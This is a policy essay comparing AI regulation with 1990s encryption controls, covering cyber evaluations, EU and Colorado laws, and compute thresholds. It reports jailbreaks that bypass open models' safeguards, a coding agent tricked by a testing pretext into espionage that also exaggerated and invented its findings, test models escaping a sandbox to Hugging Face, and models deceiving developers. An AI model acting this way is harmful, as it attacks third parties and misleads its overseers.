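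AI differs from encryption most in the cost of making a leading model. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, University of Surrey academics Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) put training programmes for the best models of 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars each, and cite projections of one to three billion by late 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual scale for this work, costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Officials in the 1990s had nothing like such a cluster to find, inspect or refuse to supply. The chips are also concentrated in a few places, and export rules on chips rely on this concentration. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

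Training a model costs less for anyone willing to be a few years behind. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms alone halve the computing needed for a given level of ability roughly every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed falls about 23-fold in three years. Matching a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than ten million in 2026. The cost of breaking a 40-bit key fell in much the same way, and a rule that relies on AI being expensive will become less effective for the same reason.

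However, far fewer countries make leading AI models than made encryption products. A 1999 survey found encryption products from 35 foreign countries, while the 50 top-ranked AI models all come from the United States or China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The Clinton administration needed most of the industrial world to adopt key recovery and could not persuade it. A government that wanted common limits on the strongest AI models would mainly need one other government to agree, though a difficult one. China has its own worries about AI. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting tools that use AI to find security flaws (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026)).

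### What a provider can see

Makers of encryption software could not see what people did with it, but a company that runs an AI model on its own servers receives every request in readable form. It can flag dangerous requests with other software, ban customers, and tighten its defences when someone finds a way round them.

None of this works once the weights are public, AISI notes, and anyone who has them can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers mostly got past this by asking a few more times. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got round the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model, in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never worked against protected versions of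 Anthropic's Claude models. Their employer, Anthropic, competes with open models, but CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also says that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist trick questions.

Even a provider that sees a request may not know its purpose. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a case that Anthropic reported in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks by itself, for espionage. The group told the model that the task was a test of an organisation's defences, and the model then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work against about 30 targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government. A few of the break-ins succeeded. The model also exaggerated its findings and invented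 some, so people had to check its work.

The lie worked because security testers and intruders ask for much the same things, such as where a network is weak and whether someone could get in. Only the tester has the owner's consent, but that may not be clear from a request. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, which no maker of encryption software could have done from its customers' messages. A long series of requests probably gives a provider better evidence than any single one, but some of the damage may have happened by the time the series is long enough.

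Providers therefore also sort people by who they are, as export officials did with banks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find security flaws and build working attacks by itself. The company restricted access to a group of trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This arrangement is easier to enforce than the bank exemption, because the company can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. Its familiar disadvantage is that independent researchers may have an equally good reason to use the model but no institution to vouch for them.

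### Foreign availability in 2026

Surveys of foreign encryption in the 1990s only counted products, whereas AI evaluators can give American and foreign models the same tasks and compare the results.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which the British and American institutes published on 23 July 2026, uses two tests. The first, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, presents 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. It scores how far a model gets towards an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to attack the computer. The second, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

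The table shows results for Kimi K3, the leading American closed models, and GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open model at hacking a month earlier. The American models' average ExploitBench score comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading American models (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
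| Flaws, out of 41, that gave full control of the target | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. A real attack would be harder, because the simulated network had no defenders and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

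The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. The gap may therefore be smaller for a criminal than it appears in the table.

AISI's separate July analysis found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, the gap between open and closed models was almost seven months. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Open models were also cheaper to run at their advertised prices. One attempt at the network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, against $85 for the closed models they were compared with. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, but it did not get as far.

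AISI cautioned that these figures might not hold, because two closed models had made unusually large advances in April and open models might not match them. GLM-5.3 provided partial evidence in September. Fasano and colleagues judged that, like Mythos Preview five months earlier, it was strong at building complete attacks by itself. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best recorded result for an open model, though still behind the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Epoch AI judged it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

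The closed models have kept improving too. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

On the evidence so far, a control that held back only American closed models would therefore delay the spread of this ability by about half a year. The estimate covers only hacking, and AISI warns against applying it to other abilities. It also has the same weakness as the surveys of the 1990s: it measures what foreign products can do, not how many attackers use them.

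### Direct help in causing damage

Officials controlled encryption because it hid information from them. A smuggler could use PGP to hide his messages, but he still had to move the goods himself. An AI model can do part of the harmful work. Vermeer thought in 2024 that the national security risks of spreading encryption were probably smaller than those people were considering for AI.

Delaying the spread of AI can bring a more lasting benefit than delaying the spread of encryption did. Each year that the encryption controls held back foreign products gave the NSA another year of readable messages, but that benefit ended when the products arrived. With AI, software companies can use a delay to fix flaws before attackers have the same tools, and the fixes remain useful after attackers get them. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

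The time is short, though, and attackers can exploit a flaw until users install the fix. In a controlled test, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users and work backwards to the flaws. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Woodward and Rogoyski worry most about poorly funded organisations with old systems, which face better-equipped attackers and cannot easily use AI for defence.

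Controls on AI can also leave people less protected, as the encryption controls did. In July 2025, Google's AI security agent found a serious flaw in a widely used database program that only attackers had known about, and the makers fixed it before anyone exploited it. In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Many of the signatories had a commercial interest in open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not signed, were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. The argument that defenders need equally capable tools is weaker for AI than it was for encryption, because a strong key protects its user without helping an attacker break someone else's, while a model that finds flaws helps whoever runs it first.

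Moonshot tried to separate hacking skills from general programming skills by removing hacking-related material from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's own hacking test, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without this precaution, AsiaOne reports. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Export-grade encryption was also deliberately weakened, but its makers could weaken it as much as they liked by shortening the key. Hacking and programming skills overlap so much that Moonshot's filter removed only part of the model's hacking skill, and the model still did better than its predecessor.

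AI models can also do harm that nobody intended. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue", because people had switched off the safeguards and failed to seal the test environment. Encryption programs have never broken into a company during testing. A rule that punishes bad purposes would miss a case like this, because the purpose was a safety test.

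### What writers have drawn from the comparison

The comparison between AI and encryption goes back at least to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report by 26 researchers from universities, companies and campaign groups. It suggested that encryption might be the default comparison for people seeking lessons on governing AI. The report stressed that AI is dual-use, meaning that the same systems and knowledge serve civilian and military, helpful and harmful ends. This is still true, but the comparison fitted AI better in 2018, when training a leading model was much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the final training run for leading models has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. The comparison still suits published models, but the few companies that can afford to build the next leading model are much easier to regulate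 than programmers were in the 1990s.

Vermeer warns against handling AI the way governments handled encryption. He compares technologies by, among other things, how hard it is to enter the field and whether governments can control some physical part of it. Encryption is easy to enter and has no physical part that governments can control. If AI remains expensive, dangerous and dependent on special equipment, he thinks nuclear controls may offer better lessons. If people can one day make dangerous models cheaply on ordinary computers, aggressive controls might fail and set national security against economic interests, as they did with encryption. In that case, he would look to genetic engineering, where scientists agreed on limits to their own research in the 1970s. He advises policymakers to be wary of any rule that depends heavily on controlling the spread of software or model weights.

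The best reply to Vermeer's warning is that model weights are easier to keep secret than cryptography was. By the time officials tried to contain public-key encryption, its inventors had explained it in print and any competent programmer could rebuild it. A company's weights start out secret, and a company that sells access to its model has its own reasons to keep them secret. Even if it publishes how it trained the model, others can't reproduce the weights without the chips and the money. Vermeer's warning is much stronger for models whose weights are already public, because restricting them later would face the same problem as a ban on PGP.

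Woodward and Rogoyski say that the encryption controls failed. They draw the usual lesson that export controls struggle against software people can copy and share almost for free, and add that experts who can build advanced models can move to whichever country pays best. Their verdict overlooks that officials wanted a delay, and the National Research Council found that they got some. Their point about experts is also in some tension with their own figures, since a researcher who moves abroad cannot take a three-billion-dollar computing cluster along.

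The comparison with encryption became more pressing in June 2026, when the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. In an article that year on Anthropic and export controls, Reinsch warned that strict controls send buyers elsewhere and cited encryption as one example. The obvious objection is that the government was controlling a different kind of thing in 2026. Officials in the 1990s could block the sale of an encryption program but could not recall copies already made. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the June order restricted access to a running service, which a company can switch off.

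The ability to cut off access to an AI service makes the control more effective, and may also give foreign customers more reason to leave. A bank that bought strong encryption in 1999 could keep using it whatever Washington decided next, but a bank that relies on an American AI service could lose access. Woodward and Rogoyski think satellite navigation is a close parallel. The United States deliberately made its GPS signal less accurate for civilians until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though Europe had been a US ally for decades.

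## Regulating AI by sector and use

A government can regulate what people do with an AI service instead of switching it off. The European Union and Colorado have both passed general laws of this kind, and both have since postponed or narrowed them. Older laws on medical devices, lending and discrimination already apply to AI because they cover an activity regardless of the tool used.

### Banned and high-risk uses in the EU

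The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The original Article 5 banned eight practices, including inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and building face-recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. These bans have applied since February 2025.

Most of the Act's detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, which remain legal. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, border control, and courts and elections. The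 law firm Gowling WLG warns in *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6* that many organisations think only of regulated products and overlook their own software for recruitment, insurance or financial risk scoring.

The company that puts a high-risk system on the market, called the provider, must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. An organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, mainly has to follow the provider's instructions, keep the logs and assign competent people to oversee it.

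Classification depends largely on what the provider says the system is for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base this intended purpose on the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Providers can therefore influence which category their products fall into, but the draft limits this for general-purpose systems. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes that use. On this reading, an assistant sold for any office task could be high-risk even if most customers use it to write emails.

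The Act's exemption for Annex III systems is narrow, covering some that perform only a limited task and do not materially influence the decision. Enzai, which sells compliance software, points out that the draft treats linked components as one system, so a company cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a hiring tool into small modules. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not change the classification either, because it does not change the system's purpose.

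The Commission had to publish its guidelines on high-risk AI systems by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026), but the draft appeared in May. It includes more than 130 pages of examples (Wilson Sonsini, *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act*, 2026). The final version, which will not bind the courts, is due by the end of the year (EU AI Regulation Decoded, *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*).

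The high-risk duties have not started. Annex III systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026 and products a year later, but the EU has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, legislators blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that they chose fixed dates over a conditional delay. Most systems already on sale when the duties start will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

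The same law added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. A provider breaks the law by selling a system intended to make such images, or one that lacks adequate safeguards when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result. The second condition applies even to a general image generator whose maker has no bad purpose, so it is closer to a safety rule for the tool than to a rule about use. A user breaks the law only by using a system to make such images.

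### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but never put it into effect. Its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, later called it "pretty aggressive" and told CBS News (2026) that he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time. xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, sued in April 2026, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists the requirements the legislature dropped, including compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a general duty of reasonable care.

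The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to software that processes personal data and produces output, such as a score or recommendation, that helps someone make a decision about a person. Its duties begin when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Consequential decisions are those about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services. The law leaves out advertising, search, routine scheduling, fraud prevention, and cybersecurity.

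An organisation that uses such software must tell people beforehand, which it can do with a prominent public notice. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must not simply accept the software's recommendation. Developers must describe a tool's intended uses, limitations and categories of training data, but only if they marketed, configured or licensed it for such decisions.

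Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and in most cases he must first give the offender 60 days to correct the violation. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work in the first financial year, assuming it would require an additional 0.4 of a full-time position.

Colorado's law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though xAI's lawsuit could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). In October, the suit was continuing and enforcement was suspended (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* still gives the January date, which is also his deadline for adopting detailed rules. The August draft specified what employers must tell a rejected applicant and who was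 qualified to review the decision, but regulators were still asking the public which of two competing tests for AI tools to use (Fisher Phillips, *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*).

Business and consumer groups both criticised the interim draft rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, called some requirements operationally infeasible. He also objected that the department's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" was not binding, and he asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. EPIC, the privacy group that surveyed encryption laws in 1999, joined two consumer organisations in asking for stronger rules.

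California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but use a different test. They apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment, and only to businesses above certain sizes (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A tool that ranks applicants for a manager who then studies the files and decides for herself probably falls under Colorado's law but not California's. The Federal Trade Commission has also proposed a policy under which companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state laws such as Colorado's risk deceiving consumers (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*).

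### Regulators that already supervise a sector

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. It can ask for clinical evidence about that purpose without having to judge everything else the code might do. Congress excluded some software in 2016, including programs that give health professionals recommendations and let them check the basis for those recommendations, unless the programs analyse medical images or signals.

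Colorado's legislators largely left such sectors to their existing regulators. Their law exempts devices that the FDA oversees and most health providers, except when those providers hire staff. Insurers that already follow the state's rules on algorithms count as complying, and lenders can usually rely on the notices that federal credit law requires. The EU's Omnibus similarly allows the Commission to limit AI Act duties where a product law already gives equal protection.

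Deferring to sector regulators works only if they cover the new tools. Monitaur says that SR 26-2, American guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, leaves out generative AI and AI agents (Monitaur). Monitaur sells AI governance software to insurers and banks, so it profits from worry about such gaps. If its account is right, a law that defers to the banks' regulator would leave out these systems too.

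| Rule | What brings a system under it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, original eight bans | A forbidden practice | In effect since February 2025 |
| EU, bans on sexual images | A forbidden purpose, or missing safeguards | In effect since 2 December 2026 |
| EU, high-risk uses in Annex III | The provider's intended purpose | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| EU, high-risk products in Annex I | Being a regulated product or a safety component of one | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
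| Colorado's law | Influence on a consequential decision | Due to start 1 January 2027, with xAI's suit unresolved in October |
| California's rules | Replacing human judgment in a significant decision | Due to start 1 January 2027 |
| US medical device law | The maker's intended medical use | In force |

### Arguments for regulating uses

Advocates argue that harm depends on context. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compares AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argues that lawmakers should regulate those products and leave motors alone. Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?* traces part of his reasoning to "AI safety is not a model property", an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that forcing developers to make models safe may not stop serious bad actors, who can get around the safeguards.

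The comparison between AI models and motors fits decisions about people very well. An applicant whom a program rejects because of her ethnicity suffers the same wrong whether the program is a large model or a spreadsheet. The comparison fits hacking less well, because the model does much of the harmful work itself. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also see what its customers do with it, while a motor factory can't see what its customers build.

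Advocates also trust regulators who know a field. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation* cites HIPAA, the federal law on health records, which predates most medical AI and still governs how AI tools handle patients' data. An essay in Fortune (2026) compares AI with driving and practising medicine, which the law regulates because of their consequences. It also argues that officials who test a model before release would have to foresee every task, setting and tool, including tools that do not exist yet, so it recommends continuous evaluation of systems in real use. This is a good reason not to rely on a single test before release, but such tests still reveal some dangerous abilities.

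Use-based rules also leave developers free to experiment. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who argued that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable for what others did with them, only big companies with large legal teams could make such tools. Howard wanted governments to regulate applications in health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Perault similarly argues that complex rules about the mathematics of model-building would burden small companies without protecting any victim of fraud. His conclusion suits his employer, which invests in such companies, but critics without that interest share it.

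The last argument is that nobody can contain software. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, from Ng's newsletter, praises the Federal Trade Commission for pursuing fake reviews but not the makers of the models that write them. The maker of an open-weight model cannot control what others do with it. Even a model trained to refuse could hardly tell an honest customer from a spammer asking for the same review. The containment argument is much weaker for models that stay on a developer's servers.

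### Objections to regulating uses

Ball and Ramakrishnan think use-based rules are often broader than Perault's hammer analogy suggests, and give the EU's AI Act and several American state bills as examples. A rule for the most advanced models affects perhaps five to ten American firms, while a rule for uses can reach every employer, landlord, school and lender that adopts the tool. Developers then lose sales, because customers who fear paperwork buy less AI. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* makes the same argument, that regulating only by "use" or "risk" sounds friendlier to markets but often gives the law a far broader scope.

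The number of proposals supports this worry. American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the research group LawAI. However, not all of these bills regulated particular uses of AI, and a narrow use-based rule need not be expensive to comply with. Colorado's second attempt requires far less of companies than its first, but it also gives the people affected less protection.

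A deployer may also lack the knowledge to carry out its duties. A school that buys a general-purpose model can't inspect its training data. Colorado requires developers to supply the necessary information, but lets them withhold trade secrets if they disclose that they are doing so. In the EU, someone who changes a general-purpose system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The original maker normally has to help, but not if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses, in which case the organisation with the least information has the heaviest duties.

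Some dangers arise outside any regulated use. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about models that deceive their developers during training, before any employer or hospital has bought them. A list of high-risk uses would also not have covered the OpenAI test models that reached Hugging Face's systems. People who already intend to break the law are a separate problem, since they will not file the required notices. Advocates of use-based rules can answer that criminal law covers break-ins and that no rule deters everyone. That answer is reasonable for fraud, where police can pursue the offender and courts can order repayment, but much weaker for damage that nobody can undo.

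Finally, rules that describe a purpose can leave honest firms unsure what is covered. The American export rule of January 2020 on image-analysis software controlled programs that let the user pick out objects in aerial images, standardised the images, trained a neural network on them, and used it to find similar objects. Aitel thought only the last function was distinctive, because almost any work in machine learning involves the other three. He wanted rules to set numerical limits, such as letting a company export a chip with 15-nanometre features but not one with 7-nanometre features. Hoefer (2025), in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, instead wants tiers based on risk and intended use, with strict limits on military and surveillance models and freer movement for those used in medicine or climate science.

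The 40-bit limit had the clarity Aitel asks for, but it soon went out of date. Phrases such as "materially influence" stay applicable for longer, but they leave companies uncertain until regulators or courts settle the borderline cases.

### One model in three jobs

Suppose a hospital group with sites in Dublin and Denver subscribes to one general-purpose model. Recruiters use it to rank job applicants, nurses ask it about treatment, and the IT department uses it to search the appointment system for security flaws. All three jobs use the same model weights but fall under different rules.

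| Job | Dublin | Denver |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants | High-risk under Annex III, with duties from 2 December 2027 | Consequential decision, with notice, explanation and review from 1 January 2027 |
| Advising a nurse on treatment | Probably a medical device if sold for this purpose, and high-risk from 2 August 2028 | Mostly exempt from Colorado's law; FDA rules if it is a device |
| Searching software for flaws | No high-risk category | Cybersecurity is expressly outside the law |

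Recruitment is the easy case. Both laws name employment, and Colorado's exemption for hospitals does not extend to hiring.

The nurse's question is harder because its legal status depends on the seller and on the details of the task. If the company sells a general assistant and never promotes it for medicine, American device law may not apply. If it sells a medical version, the 2016 exclusion might still cover it, provided the nurse can check the reasons for its answer herself. A model can explain its answer on request, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached that answer, so this check is doubtful. In Dublin, a tool for deciding which emergency patients to treat first is on the Annex III list, so the duties that apply to it start eight months earlier than those for a tool that only advises on treatment.

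No use-based rule in the table covers searching for software flaws, the ability that worries security officials most. This makes some sense, because a hospital that looks for weaknesses in its own system is doing something useful. An intruder who asks the same model the same questions about that system commits a crime once he breaks in. Until then, the main obstacles he faces are the developer's safeguards and any legal requirements that apply to the model itself.

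The use can also change during a conversation. A ward manager in Denver might ask the model to tidy a staff rota, which Colorado treats as routine scheduling. She then pastes in three job applications and asks which applicant is best. If the answer influences her choice, the hospital should already have notified the applicants, and it must explain the decision to those she rejects. If she then asks about a patient's dose, most of the law's duties no longer apply.

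The company that supplies the model may have no duties in this conversation. Colorado exempts a chatbot that nobody markets, configures or intends for consequential decisions, if its usage policy prohibits them. The manager's intention probably ends that exemption for the hospital, but the supplier did not sell the model for hiring. The supplier can see her request but has little obligation to act on it. The hospital has that obligation but may not know about the request unless it checks its staff's conversations.

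In Dublin, the supplier's instructions matter more. If they do not clearly exclude recruitment, the system is likely to be high-risk from the start. If they do exclude it, the hospital might become the provider of a high-risk system because of a single question typed by a manager. It isn't clear that a single request changes a system's purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this.

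### Comparison with the encryption exemptions

Regulators can sort some AI uses more easily than export officials could sort uses of encryption. Export officials had to rely on customers' promises, but when an employer uses AI in hiring, regulators can find the employer and demand its records, and rejected applicants have a reason to complain. Sorting remains difficult for general assistants, where the law again relies on documents that the seller writes. The draft EU guidelines are stricter about these documents than the 1998 export rules were about customers' promises, since they call for comparing the seller's stated limits with its advertising.

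Diversion, the use of a tool outside its permitted purpose, matters less when a law attaches duties to the purpose. Copying a program could defeat an encryption exemption, but Colorado lets people keep an AI model at home and imposes duties once someone uses it to make a decision about another person, so copying the model does not avoid them. Diversion becomes a serious problem again where the ability itself is dangerous, as with finding software flaws.

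The categories are multiplying, as the encryption exemptions did. The EU's list of bans has grown from eight to ten, and the Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it. Colorado's definition of covered software already excludes 14 kinds of technology, from calculators to spell-checkers. Anyone left out of the encryption exemptions stayed under the controls, whereas a use of AI that appears on no list is free of these rules, which then do not protect the people it harms. Until this month, the AI Act's bans did not cover apps that turn an ordinary photograph of a woman into a nude one.

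## Regulating AI models and their developers

A rule on the model itself needs no list of uses, so it can cover abilities such as finding software flaws, which the EU's and Colorado's lists leave out. But legislators must decide which models are capable enough to regulate before anyone knows how customers will use them. Most have relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. The EU set its compute threshold, the amount at which extra duties begin, at 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). American measures have generally used 10²⁶, ten times as much.

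### Counting training compute

One way to estimate the figure is from the hardware. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days and 10²⁶ in about 116.

The other way to estimate training compute starts from the model's size and the amount of training data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) puts the training data of leading models at about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes roughly six operations for every weight the model uses on it. A model that uses 500 billion weights per token would therefore need about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one.

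Both estimates describe pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then train it further, for instance with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that this later training once took about 1% of the total, and that by 2025 observers put it at 10 to 20%.

They also list questions that a legal definition has to settle. One is whether to count repeated work when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. Another is whether to count the computing used when existing models generate training data for new ones. The most awkward case is a model above the threshold that invents a better design, which its developer then uses to train an equally strong successor below the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 answer some of these questions by counting the computing spent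 on synthetic data and fine-tuning. American states could answer differently, so a model might fall under the law in one state and not in another.

Chips perform operations faster on 8-bit numbers than on more precise 16-bit ones. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in the 8-bit format. An inspector who knew only how many chips a company had could be wrong by that factor about how many operations they could perform.

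### Duties in Europe, California and New York

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone them. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free open-source models are generally exempt from the first two duties. Caputo asked early in 2025 whether the definition of a general-purpose model covered GPT-3, or even GPT-2. Under the Commission's July guidelines, a model that generates text generally qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations, which includes GPT-3 but not GPT-2.

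Models that reach the 10²⁵ line are presumed to have "systemic risk". The provider can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a model below the line or change the number. A provider whose model reaches the line has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must then test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Most large American developers signed a voluntary code of practice that spells out these duties, though Meta refused. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

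In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which used the same threshold and would have made developers liable for failing to take reasonable care against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

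A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic information about each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher, but amendments brought it close to California's law.

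| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, all general-purpose models | Broad abilities, generally above 10²³ operations | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force, but models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| EU, systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Same dates, with fines possible since August 2026 |
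| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Published safety plan, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026, with penalties up to $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same figures as California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Due to start 1 January 2027, with penalties up to $3 million for repeat violations |

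### The 2025 export rule on model weights

The Biden administration also brought compute thresholds into export law. In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Commerce Department published a rule that dealt mainly with AI chips. The Regulatory Review's *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025) describes how the rule freed allies from limits on the number of chips they could buy and barred sales to countries under American arms embargoes. The rule also added classification 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company needed a licence to send such weights almost anywhere, although an exception covered firms based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

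The entry did not cover published weights or closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The department judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. Officials had treated encryption similarly in January 2000, when they let people post source code online. Unlike the encryption rules, the exclusion for weaker closed models automatically tied the control to what foreigners could already download.

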